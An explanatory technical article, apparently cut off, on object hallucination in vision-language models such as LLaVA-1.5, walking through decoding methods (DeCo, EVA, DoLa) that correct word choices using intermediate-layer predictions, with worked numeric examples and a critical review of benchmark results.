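# Correcting hallucinated words with visual evidence from a multimodal model's intermediate layers

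## How a vision-language model chooses a word, and how its layers can be read

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, for example to caption a photograph or answer a question about a chart. These models sometimes name an object that is not in the image, or confirm that it is there when a user asks, a mistake called object hallucination. One family of remedies leaves the trained model unchanged and only affects how it picks each next word. These methods read a provisional answer from an intermediate layer, meaning any layer of the language model before the last, and use it to adjust the final scores for the candidate words.

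*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes an error by an earlier generation of captioning system. Given a photograph of a plate of food with broccoli, the system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the photograph shows no fork. To find out where the word came from, the researchers used two auxiliary models. One received only the image and predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The other received only the preceding words of the caption, and its top guess for the next word was "fork", ahead of "spoon" and "bowl". This example illustrates the language prior, a model's tendency to produce words that text alone makes likely, whatever the image shows.

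The prior doesn't explain every invented object, since a model can also mistake one thing for another. But Rohrbach and colleagues found that the systems that hallucinated more tended to make the errors a text-only model would make. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found a related pattern in newer models. Depending on the model, between 42% and 55% of the invented objects belonged to the ten kinds that appear most often in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. The count doesn't show whether the habit comes from the text or from the pictures, because common objects are common in both.

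### One step of a caption

Much of the research on these methods uses LLaVA-1.5 (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an open model from 2023 with a design simple enough to follow by hand. It joins CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, to Vicuna, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. A small network called the projector connects the two (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*).

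Suppose the 7-billion-parameter version has received the broccoli photograph and a request for a caption, and has so far written "A plate of food with broccoli and a". The next word comes about like this:

1. The encoder takes the image at 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into patches 14 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. That makes 24 × 24 = 576 vectors, the number of image tokens that *Visual Funnel* (2025) gives for this model.
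2. The projector maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. In the first LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, a single matrix did this: $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the image features and $H_v$ the resulting image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead.
3. The model puts the image tokens and the text tokens (words or pieces of words) into one sequence. For the language model the image tokens are extra context, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, so LLaVA's designers did not have to change its architecture.
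4. The sequence goes through Vicuna's decoder layers, *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) counts 32 of them, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position.
5. The output head turns the vector at the last position, the one for "a", into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities.

Step 4 matters most for what follows. The vector that a layer produces at one position is its hidden state. Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state at the last position after layer $\ell$. Then

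$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $F_\ell$ is the layer's update. The update also draws on the vectors at earlier positions, through the mechanism known as attention, and this is how information from the image tokens reaches the position that predicts the next word. No layer starts afresh. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, accordingly treat the whole stack as a series of small revisions to a running guess about the next token.

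With $\phi$ for the output head and $N$ for the number of layers, step 5 is

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\phi(h_N))_x, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_x = \frac{e^{z_x}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

*MLLM Can See?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one of the main correction methods, describes the last step in the same way. After the model picks a token, it adds the token to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next one. The 576 image tokens stay the same while the text grows.

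Other models differ mostly in the first two steps. InstructBLIP compresses the image into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model. Qwen2-VL keeps each image's original proportions, so the number of image tokens varies.

LLaVA-1.5's training gives one reason to expect a strong language prior. Liu and colleagues trained its projector on 558,000 image-text pairs and then tuned the model on 665,000 examples. Vicuna had already learned to predict words from a far larger body of plain text.

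### Picking a token from the probabilities

After softmax gives each word a probability, the model still needs a rule for choosing one, called a decoding strategy. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), covers the common ones. To see how they differ, suppose the last layer gives "fork" a probability of 0.40, "carrot" 0.30, "spoon" 0.15 and "bowl" 0.08, and all other words share the remaining 0.07.

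Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, so it writes "fork" and moves on. It never reconsiders.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial sentences, extends each one, and finally outputs the sentence with the highest overall probability. With two beams, it keeps both "fork" and "carrot" after the first step. If the best word after "fork" has a probability of 0.3 and the best word after "carrot" has 0.6, the overall probabilities are 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the carrot sentence is now more probable. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that searching for the most probable sentence when generating long open-ended text gives output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in loops.

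The same paper proposed nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling. It takes the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold $p$, discards the rest, rescales, and draws one at random. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) writes this as

$$P_p(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\sum_{y' \in S_p} P(y')} \ \text{ if } y \in S_p, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

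where $S_p$ is that smallest set. With $p = 0.9$ the set here has four words with a total of 0.93, so "fork" comes out with a probability of 0.43 and "carrot" with 0.32. Some correction methods borrow this cut-off for another purpose: they use it to select the candidate tokens, the few most probable tokens at the last layer, and let their correction choose only among those.

All three strategies start from the last layer's probabilities. A correction method changes the logits and then applies one of these strategies, so it needs no retraining.

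### Reading a layer before the last

Because every layer adds to the same running vector, the last hidden state is any earlier one plus all the updates after it:

$$h_N = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{N} F_k(h_{k-1}).$$

The logit lens drops the sum and applies the model's own output head directly to the intermediate state, computing $\mathrm{softmax}(\phi(h_\ell))$ as though the later layers had contributed nothing. Many papers on decoding call this early exit. Belrose and colleagues trace the technique to 2020 work on GPT-2, a text-only model in which the distributions from successive layers moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. On the broccoli photograph, the lens would rank "fork", "carrot" and the other words at each of the 32 layers, showing whether "fork" rises or falls from layer to layer.

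A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a fact they already know, such as whether an image contains a fork. Alain and Bengio introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). According to *LPASS* (2025), researchers studying language models usually place one probe after each layer and compare the probes' performance to get a sense of where in the network the information sits. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this means 32 probes.

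The logit lens shows which next token a layer's hidden state would make most likely if the model stopped there. A probe tests whether a trained classifier can recover a given fact from that state, even if the model never uses the fact to choose a word. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same layer. Both also have known weaknesses. The lens returns nonsensical tokens for some models, and a probe can rely on features that don't affect the model's output.

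Several correction methods also need a number for how far one layer's prediction lies from another's. The usual choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two probability distributions with their average. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{M(x)}.$$

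KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. It depends on the order of the two distributions and can be infinite. The Jensen–Shannon version gives the same value in either order and is always finite. It is zero when the distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 when no token has nonzero probability in both. If one layer splits its probability 0.7 to 0.3 between "carrot" and "fork" and another splits it 0.3 to 0.7, the divergence is about 0.12. This measures how much the layers disagree but doesn't show which layer is right.

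### Counting invented objects

The oldest of the common tests is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It has a version per object and a version per caption:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

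A program extracts the nouns from each caption, uses a list of synonyms to match them to the 80 COCO objects ("player" becomes "person"), and checks them against the image's labels and its human-written captions. The broccoli caption mentions two listed objects, broccoli and fork, and one of them is absent from the image, so the caption adds one hallucinated object out of two to $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ and one faulty caption to $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$. Lower scores are better for both metrics.

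CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. When Li and colleagues prompted the original LLaVA to "Generate a short caption of the image", 32.7% of its captions contained an invented object. When they asked for "a brief description of the given image", the captions grew by about 40% and the figure rose to 62.7%. Recent work tends to ask for long answers. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) requests a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens. The decoding strategy also matters, but less. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured a per-caption score of 45.0% for uncorrected LLaVA-1.5 with greedy search and 48.8% with either beam search or nucleus sampling. A CHAIR score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt, caption length and decoding strategy.

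Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid this. It replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are not. POPE picks the absent objects at random (random questions), from the objects most frequent in the whole dataset (popular questions), or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image (adversarial questions). For an image of a set table without a fork, the fork question would probably be adversarial.

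The full POPE benchmark has 27,000 questions over three image collections, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). Papers mostly report F1, which combines precision and recall. A model that answers "yes" to every POPE question gets an F1 of about 67%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.3% on the random questions, 86.1% on the popular ones and 84.2% on the adversarial ones. Small differences in POPE scores may not be reliable, because the ranking of models shifted noticeably when *RePOPE* (2025) corrected errors in the underlying COCO labels.

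MME, by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), is a broader test with 14 subtasks. Each image has two yes/no questions, one with the correct answer yes and the other no. The score for a subtask is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly plus the percentage of images for which it answers both correctly, so the maximum is 200. Hallucination studies often use only the four subtasks on existence, count, position and colour, as *Generate, but Verify* (2025) does.

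*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines free descriptions with yes/no questions on 1,004 images, and covers objects' attributes and relations as well as their existence. It reports CHAIR together with a coverage score, the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions, because a model can score well on CHAIR by mentioning very little. The per-object and per-description rates can also differ widely. Only 4.6% of the objects named by GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, were invented, but 30.7% of its descriptions contained at least one invented object.

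### The disagreement over the layers

The logit lens sometimes shows an intermediate layer ranking the right object first and the last layer outputting a wrong one. In an example from Wang, Chen and colleagues, the picture contains an umbrella but no bird. "Umbrella" is probable from layer 18 onwards, but by the last layer it has dropped below "bird". Researchers disagree about how to use such an intermediate layer. Some add its scores to the last layer's because they think it holds visual evidence that later layers override. Others treat its prediction as immature and subtract its scores. A third group tries to reconcile all the layers instead of choosing one. Adding and subtracting the scores have opposite effects on the choice of word, so at most one can help for a given layer and word.

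## The view that the model sees the object and later layers override it

The case for adding an intermediate layer's scores to the last layer's comes mainly from *MLLM Can See?*, the source of the umbrella and bird example. This paper, which Wang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, introduced a method called DeCo (Dynamic Correction Decoding with Preceding-Layer Knowledge). Wang and colleagues argue that when a model names an absent object, its intermediate layers have often identified what is really in the picture. The last few layers then raise the probability of words that the language prior favours, and these overtake the correct word.

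If this view is right, improving the model's vision isn't the only way to correct hallucinated words. A forward pass (one run of an input through the model) already computes the hidden state at every layer, so a decoding method could find the correct word in an intermediate layer and restore it in the output. Wang and colleagues present the view as a hypothesis and support each part with an experiment.

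### Probing for objects that are not there

The first experiment tests whether the hidden states distinguish objects in the image from objects that are absent. Wang and colleagues trained 32 probes, one for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. Each input contained an image, the request "Describe the image." and the start of an answer, "The image contains", followed by the name of an object. Each probe used the hidden state at the last position, that of the object's name, to classify the object as present or absent. The researchers trained the probes on 1,200 balanced pairs of present and absent objects from COCO photographs, built with POPE's procedure but kept separate from its test questions.

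They tested the probes on POPE's three sets of questions and on AMBER. For AMBER, they had LLaVA-1.5 describe the 1,004 images, extracted the objects it named, and labelled each one as present or absent. The absent objects were therefore the model's own hallucinations. Some of the objects were outside COCO's 80 categories, so the probes had not been trained on them.

The best of the 32 probes was highly accurate on objects that were in the image and about 80% accurate on objects that were not. Both figures matter because a probe that always answered "absent" would get every invented object right. Together, they mean that a small classifier could usually reject an invented object that the model had just said was in the image. Accuracy was higher before the final layers, then declined gradually.

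Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of LLaVA, one whose image encoder takes 224 by 224 pixel images and one whose encoder takes 336 by 336. The probes did better on absent objects with the higher-resolution images, which the team takes as indirect support for the probing method. But the two versions also have different language model weights, so resolution may not be the only reason for the improvement.

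This experiment does not establish the claim about decoding, because the probe reads the hidden state at the object's name, when the name is already part of the input, and the model chooses the word one position earlier. A model might be able to check "fork" against the picture once the word is there and still have had no better word available when it wrote "fork". The second experiment examines the earlier position.

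### How the correct word loses its lead

In the umbrella example, LLaVA's caption for an image of a beach mentions a green chair and a small bird. The wrong words, "green" and "bird", only become probable around layer 30. The probabilities of the correct words, "blue" and "umbrella", follow the same course as each other and drop sharply from that layer on.

To see whether this was typical, Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 random COCO images. They extracted every object the model mentioned that was not in the image, along with the text before it. From "Additionally, there is a car.", for example, they extracted the invented object "car" and the preceding text "Additionally, there is a". They then fed the preceding text back into the model and recorded every layer's prediction for the next word.

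Wang and colleagues compared only the candidate tokens, using a threshold of 0.9 at the last layer, and kept only cases where the candidates included at least one ground-truth token. They called a ground-truth token "activated" at a layer if its probability there exceeded the invented token's by some margin, and tried margins of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Activated tokens appeared mainly between layers 20 and 28, later than the layers where the probes did best. They attributed this difference to the different set-ups.

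To find out what pushed the correct words down, Wang and colleagues gave the model the text without the image and collected the candidates again. The invented token was still among them in 91.05% of cases. They conclude that the model tends to produce the same wrong word with or without the image, and that its inherent knowledge "may diminish the probability of the ground truth token in the deeper layers".

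The 91.05% figure is high, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often the ground-truth tokens also appeared among the candidates without the image. The preceding text came from a model that had the picture, so it carries some visual information. A sentence about a beach, for example, makes both "umbrella" and "bird" likely. A model without the picture may also be unsure, and its candidates could then include dozens of words, among them almost any common object. If the correct words appeared nearly as often, the overlap would be weak evidence that the language prior favors the wrong word over the right one.

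The analysis also excluded cases in which no correct word was among the candidates. The pattern in layers 20 to 28 therefore describes only errors in which the model came close to a right answer, and leaves out those in which it did not recognize what was in the picture at all.

*NoLan* (2026) later reached a similar conclusion, that language priors are the primary cause of object hallucination. It corrects the output by comparing the normal scores with those from a text-only pass. It makes this comparison at the last layer, so its results support the claim about the prior but do not test the claim about intermediate layers.

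### The algorithm

DeCo turns these findings into a change to the logits. At each step of generation it works as follows:

1. Take the candidate tokens from the last layer's probabilities, with a default threshold of 0.9. The usage example in the code that Wang and colleagues released also sets a top-k threshold of 20 tokens.
2. Apply the logit lens to layers 20 to 28 and find the highest probability that any candidate reaches in any of them. The layer where this happens is the anchor layer, $A$.
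3. Find $m$, the highest probability that the anchor layer gives to any token.
4. Multiply the anchor layer's logits by $m$ and by a fixed strength $\alpha$, and add them to the last layer's logits.

With $C$ for the set of candidates, and the notation from before, this is

$$A = \arg\max_{20 \le i \le 28} \ \max_{x \in C} \ \mathrm{softmax}(\phi(h_i))_x, \qquad m = \max_x \ \mathrm{softmax}(\phi(h_A))_x,$$

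$$\text{corrected logits} = \phi(h_N) + \alpha \, m \, \phi(h_A).$$

The candidates are meant to exclude words that are probable in an intermediate layer but make no sense in the sentence. DeCo relies on the last layer to rule these out, assuming that the correct word usually still ranks near the top in that layer. As written, though, the formula uses the candidates only to choose the anchor layer, and the addition in step 4 covers the whole vocabulary.

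The factor $m$ scales the correction to the anchor layer's confidence. The correction has nearly its full strength $\alpha$ when the anchor layer's top token has a probability of 0.9, and less than a third of that strength when the probability is 0.3.

Step 2 carries most of the risk, because it assumes that the most probable candidate in those layers is a word for something in the image. Wang and colleagues measured how often this holds, which they called the hit rate, and found 61.69% for layers 20 to 28 and 71.14% for layers 15 to 28. They kept the narrower range as the default to save search time, so in almost two out of five cases the token that determines the anchor layer is not a ground-truth token.

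### A worked example

Suppose a model has to choose between "bird", "umbrella" and "kite", and the picture shows an umbrella. The last layer's logits are 5.0, 4.6 and 3.0, which give probabilities of 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07. Greedy search would write "bird". The probabilities of "bird" and "umbrella" add up to more than 0.9, so those two words are the candidates.

Now suppose that the anchor layer's logits are 2.0 for "bird", 4.0 for "umbrella" and 1.0 for "kite". The highest probability at that layer is

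$$m = \frac{e^{4}}{e^{2} + e^{4} + e^{1}} = \frac{54.60}{64.71} \approx 0.844.$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the multiplier for the anchor layer's logits is $0.6 \times 0.844 \approx 0.506$.

| Token | Last layer | Anchor layer | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 + 0.506 × 2.0 ≈ 6.01 |
| umbrella | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 + 0.506 × 4.0 ≈ 6.63 |
| kite | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 + 0.506 × 1.0 ≈ 3.51 |

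"Umbrella" now wins, with a probability of 0.63 against 0.34 for "bird".

The outcome depends on the size of two gaps. "Bird" leads by 0.4 at the last layer, and "umbrella" leads by 2.0 at the anchor layer. The correction changes the word if $\alpha m \times 2.0$ is greater than 0.4, which here requires $\alpha$ to be above about 0.24. With $\alpha = 0.1$, "bird" would remain the top-scoring word.

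The confidence factor $m$ can also change which word wins. Suppose the anchor layer's logit for "umbrella" were only 2.8 and its other two logits were unchanged. Then $m$ would be 0.62, and the correction would add only 0.30 in umbrella's favor, not enough to close the gap of 0.4. Without $m$ it would add 0.48, and "umbrella" would win. The factor is meant to block wrong corrections, but here it blocks a right one.

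A badly chosen anchor layer makes the wrong word more likely. If the anchor layer's logits are 4.0 for "bird" and 2.0 for "umbrella", the reverse of the first case, the corrected scores are about 7.03 and 5.61, and the probability of "bird" rises from 0.55 to 0.79. Nucleus sampling would have avoided the error almost half the time without the correction, but will now usually make it.

The same layer can also make a correct answer wrong. If the last layer scored "umbrella" at 5.0 and "bird" at 4.6, adding these anchor scores would put "bird" ahead by 6.63 to 6.01. DeCo applies its correction at every step, including the many where the last layer is already right, and its formula doesn't check whether the word it promotes names something in the picture. Experiments are needed to tell whether the correction does more good than harm.

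### Results on captions and questions

Wang and colleagues tested DeCo on four open models from the same period, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL, each with a 7-billion-parameter language model. For CHAIR, they asked each model to describe 500 COCO images in detail. The table shows the percentage of captions with at least one invented object, before and after the correction.

| Model | Greedy search | Beam search | Nucleus sampling |
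|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 → 37.8 | 48.8 → 33.0 | 48.8 → 42.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 → 41.2 | 55.6 → 43.8 | 54.6 → 43.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 → 27.0 | 30.6 → 24.8 | 32.6 → 30.8 |
| Qwen-VL | 46.0 → 42.2 | 41.8 → 32.0 | 49.2 → 43.8 |

For LLaVA-1.5 with greedy search, the number of faulty captions fell from 225 to 189 out of 500, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.7% to 11.1%. Every entry in the table improves, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the sizes of the improvements vary a lot. The standard error of a percentage near 40 from 500 captions is about two points, so the 1.8-point drop for MiniGPT-4 with nucleus sampling could easily be noise. The paper's headline figure, an average reduction of about 10.8%, equals the average drop in percentage points under beam search. The average drop over all twelve entries is 8.4 points.

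DeCo also did better in these tests than three rival decoding methods. DoLa, which subtracts an earlier layer's scores, raised LLaVA-1.5's rate to 47.8% with greedy search. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which subtracts the scores the model produces for a distorted copy of the image, did worse than no correction on LLaVA-1.5, at 54.0%. OPERA, which works within beam search and penalises an attention pattern that tends to precede invented words, came closest to DeCo. It reached 44.6% on LLaVA-1.5 against DeCo's 33.0%, but the two were within three points of each other on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL. DeCo took about 1.2 times as long as ordinary decoding, VCD 1.8 times and OPERA 5.1 times.

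With greedy search, DeCo raised F1 on POPE from 82.2 to 86.7 for LLaVA-1.5, from 80.0 to 84.9 for InstructBLIP, from 85.2 to 86.3 for Qwen-VL and from 58.5 to 77.4 for MiniGPT-4. The gains for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 depend on low starting points. MiniGPT-4's baseline of 58.5 is below the roughly 67 that a model would get by answering "yes" to everything, so its problem was probably not just a failure to choose between objects. Liu and colleagues' own three POPE scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B average 85.9, well above the 82.2 baseline here, though prompts and settings may account for the difference. Measured against the higher baseline, DeCo's gain for LLaVA-1.5 would be under one point.

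A caption can avoid invented objects by naming fewer objects, so DeCo's reduction in errors has to be weighed against any loss of detail. Wang and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER's description task. With greedy search, DeCo reduced the share of descriptions containing an invented object from 34.3% to 28.1%, and coverage from 48.9% to 47.5%. With beam search, the share fell from 32.4% to 25.1% and coverage from 50.7% to 46.8%. The loss in coverage is small compared with the fall in errors, though it isn't trivial under beam search.

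Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade descriptions of 100 images on a scale of 1 to 10. For LLaVA-1.5, accuracy rose from 5.21 to 7.42, while detail fell from 6.31 to 6.25 and coherence from 8.18 to 7.96. The other models also showed large gains in accuracy and small changes in the other two scores. Wang and colleagues list the slight loss of detail among the method's limitations.

Some of the benefit probably comes from preventing one error from leading to others. A caption that wrongly mentions a bird may go on to describe what the bird is doing. In one of the paper's examples, the model is describing a young man riding a skateboard and has written "In the background, there is a". Without DeCo, the model continues with a parked car and then adds a backpack that might belong to the skateboarder. With DeCo, it writes "tree" and ends the description there.

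### Which parts of the method matter

If the account is right, the choice of layer should matter. To test this, Wang and colleagues shifted the selected anchor layer by a random number between −5 and 5 and ran the models on 200 images. The per-caption rate went up from 39.3% to 45.6% for InstructBLIP, from 38.8% to 42.2% for LLaVA-1.5, from 44.5% to 47.0% for Qwen-VL and from 32.4% to 33.3% for MiniGPT-4. (The published table gives the rise for LLaVA-1.5 as 2.4 points, but the two rates differ by 3.4.)

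This control supports the selection rule but doesn't isolate its effect. A shift of at most five layers often lands on another layer between 20 and 28, so the test compares the chosen layer with its neighbours rather than with a layer picked at random from the whole model. The rise for MiniGPT-4 is about two captions in 200. There is also no uncorrected result for the same 200 images, so we can't tell how much of the benefit remains after the random shift.

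In a broader test, they restricted the anchor layer to one block of four layers at a time, from layers 1–4 to layers 29–32, for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Blocks in the first 16 layers made almost no difference. Layers 20 to 28 substantially reduced hallucination, and layers 29 to 32 reduced it very little.

Wang and colleagues read the weak result for the last block as confirmation that the correct word has been suppressed by then. A simpler explanation would hold whether or not it had been. The final layers' scores resemble the last layer's own, and adding a multiple of the last layer's logits to themselves scales all the scores by the same factor. The order of the words doesn't change, so greedy search would pick the same word as before. The block test is better evidence for the difference between the early layers and layers 20 to 28, which this argument doesn't affect.

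Hallucination fell as the strength $\alpha$ increased from 0.1, with the greatest reduction at around 0.6. When $\alpha$ is too high, the model produces odd descriptions that repeat words. The researchers suggest a lower $\alpha$ for more coherent text, or a separate repetition penalty, which is compatible with DeCo. In their own experiments they set $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.6 depending on the task, so the reported results involved some tuning. They expect that models of other families or sizes will need a different range of layers, to be found by experiment.

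When Wang and colleagues removed the confidence factor $m$, so that the anchor layer's scores were added at full strength every time, LLaVA-1.5's per-caption rate rose from 37.8% to 41.2%, losing nearly half of DeCo's improvement over the uncorrected 45.0%. Qwen-VL's rate rose from 42.2% to 45.8%, almost back to the uncorrected 46.0%. Descriptions without the factor also contained new hallucinations, such as two clocks in a giraffe enclosure. An anchor layer's scores are evidently useful mainly when that layer is confident.

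Wang and colleagues suggest in their paper that combining DeCo with methods like DoLa could give better results. According to the notes to the released code, when they tried this on LLaVA-1.5, 44.2% of captions contained an invented object, compared with 37.8% for DeCo alone and 45.0% with no correction. DoLa's subtraction had undone most of the gain from DeCo's addition.

### EVA: choosing the layer where the image makes the most difference

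DeCo selects a layer by looking for the highest probability. This seems to be a weakness, because the language prior can produce high probabilities in an intermediate layer as well as in the last one. Zhou, Zhang and Chen (2025) make this objection in *Extracting Visual Facts from Intermediate Layers for Mitigating Hallucinations* and propose EVA (Decoding by Extracting Visual Facts) to address it.

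In one of their examples, the image shows a motorcycle but the model writes "truck". The probability of "motorcycle" rises from layer 22, peaks at layer 23, and falls to a low point at layer 24, where "truck" peaks. Layers 23 and 24 are both within DeCo's range. If "truck" has the higher peak, DeCo will take layer 24 as the anchor and strengthen the error, as with the badly chosen layer above.

EVA selects the layer where the image changes the prediction most. At each step, it runs the model once with the image and text and once with the text alone, and applies the logit lens to every layer from 20 to 28 in both runs. For each layer, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions over the candidate tokens, then uses the layer with the largest divergence as the anchor. In the motorcycle example, the divergence rises and falls with the probability of "motorcycle", and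 both peak at layer 23 and dip at layer 24. Zhou and colleagues infer that a high divergence marks a layer rich in visual information.

EVA then corrects the last layer with

$$\text{corrected logits} = \phi(h_N) + \alpha \, m \left[ \phi(h_A) + J \left( \phi(h_A) - \phi(\hat{h}_A) \right) \right],$$

where $\hat{h}_A$ is the hidden state at the anchor layer in the text-only run, $J$ is the divergence at that layer, and $m$ is again the anchor layer's highest probability. The difference in the inner brackets is EVA's estimate of what the image contributed. If $J$ is zero, the formula is the same as DeCo's.

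The earlier example shows the effect of the extra term. Suppose the last layer's and anchor layer's scores are the same as before, and that without the image the anchor layer gives "bird" 3.0, "umbrella" 1.5 and "kite" 1.0. The image then contributed −1.0 to "bird", +2.5 to "umbrella" and nothing to "kite". The divergence over the three words is about 0.37 with base-2 logarithms. EVA raises the anchor layer's score for "umbrella" from 4.0 to about 4.93 and lowers its score for "bird" from 2.0 to about 1.63. With the same $\alpha$ of 0.6, the final scores are 7.10 for "umbrella" and 5.82 for "bird". "Umbrella" leads by 1.27, about twice its lead of 0.61 under DeCo.

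The extra term offers little protection at a layer where the prior dominates. If the runs with and without the image both favour "bird", then $J$ is close to zero and EVA adds the layer's preference for "bird" almost unchanged. EVA should avoid selecting such a layer because its divergence is low, but this safeguard fails when the image has little effect on any layer in the range.

Zhou and colleagues directly compared the two ways of extracting visual information. They repeated the study of 500 COCO images with LLaVA-1.5-7B and counted the cases in which a ground-truth token was more probable than the invented one, both at DeCo's chosen layer and in EVA's difference between the two runs. DeCo's layer gave 157 such cases with 259 ground-truth tokens. EVA's difference gave 170 cases with 302 tokens, which is 8% more cases and 17% more tokens. Without the total number of invented objects, the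 counts don't show how often either method fails.

The results on standard tests are also better than DeCo's in most places, by modest amounts. For LLaVA-1.5 they are:

| Test | Uncorrected | DeCo | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE F1, greedy search | 82.2 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| CHAIR per caption, greedy search | 45.0 | 37.8 | 35.6 |
| CHAIR per caption, beam search | 48.8 | 33.0 | 37.4 |
| CHAIR per object, greedy search | 14.7 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
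| MME hallucination subtasks, nucleus sampling | 565.3 | 618.3 | 651.7 |

EVA's largest gain over DeCo was for MiniGPT-4 with nucleus sampling, where F1 on POPE was 52.8 without correction, 63.8 with DeCo and 74.7 with EVA. In captioning, EVA usually produced fewer captions with invented objects than DeCo, but invented objects often made up a larger share of the objects mentioned. Excluding Qwen-VL, that share was higher with EVA in six of nine combinations of model and decoding strategy. This can happen when captions mention fewer objects overall. Qwen-VL is an extreme case. Under greedy search, EVA reduced the share of its captions containing an invented object from 46.0% to 6.8%, but Zhou and colleagues caution that the model may be producing very short sentences.

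The EVA paper seems to have taken its CHAIR and POPE figures for the uncorrected models, DoLa, OPERA, VCD and DeCo from Wang and colleagues' earlier paper rather than rerunning the methods. The figures match to the last digit, even under nucleus sampling, where repeated runs would almost certainly differ. Differences of less than a point between DeCo and EVA, as on LLaVA-1.5's POPE score, are therefore between runs by different groups on different hardware.

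Wang and colleagues concluded from LLaVA-1.5's higher overall MME scores with DeCo that the mechanism extends beyond object recognition to attributes and reasoning. Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by subtask is more mixed. DeCo improves the existence score for all four models, by as much as 44 points out of 200 for InstructBLIP. But it lowers the position score from 131.67 to 106.67 for Qwen-VL and from 66.67 to 48.33 for InstructBLIP, which also gets worse at counting. The intermediate layers may encode an object's name more reliably than its position or the number of objects. EVA recovers only part of these losses. On the complete MME test, LLaVA-1.5 with EVA improved at perception but lost some of what the paper calls its recognition capabilities. Zhou and colleagues attribute this loss to subtracting the language prior, which includes knowledge that some answers need.

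It's also unclear how much the new term contributes. Removing the weight $J$ leaves the difference between the two runs at full strength, and F1 on POPE fell only from 78.2 to 77.8 for MiniGPT-4 and from 86.3 to 86.1 for Qwen-VL. Removing the factor $m$, which comes from DeCo, lowered F1 to 76.9 and 84.6. Neither test removes the text-only run entirely, so we don't know how much the difference itself helps.

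EVA also needs more compute than DeCo because it contrasts two inputs. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that such methods need a second forward pass for each token. DeCo reuses the states from the forward pass it already runs.

*When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) adds a small correction from one intermediate layer, scaled by that layer's highest probability as in DeCo. It also subtracts the scores of another layer, where it finds that the eventual error tends to become established.

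## The view that earlier layers are immature and should be subtracted

Subtracting an earlier layer's scores, known as layer contrast, began in research on text models. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the false statements that Meta's text-only LLaMA models make about the world. The right answer in this setting is a fact the model learned in training, and Chuang and colleagues think such facts tend to appear in the next-word scores only at later layers. An earlier layer would then show roughly what the model would write without the fact, and subtracting its scores should bring out what the later layers added.

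Their example concerns the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle", a plausible but wrong answer, stays about the same from layer to layer, while the probability of "Olympia", the correct answer, rises in the higher layers. Comparing how much each word's probability has risen therefore favours "Olympia", even if "Seattle" is still more probable at the final layer.

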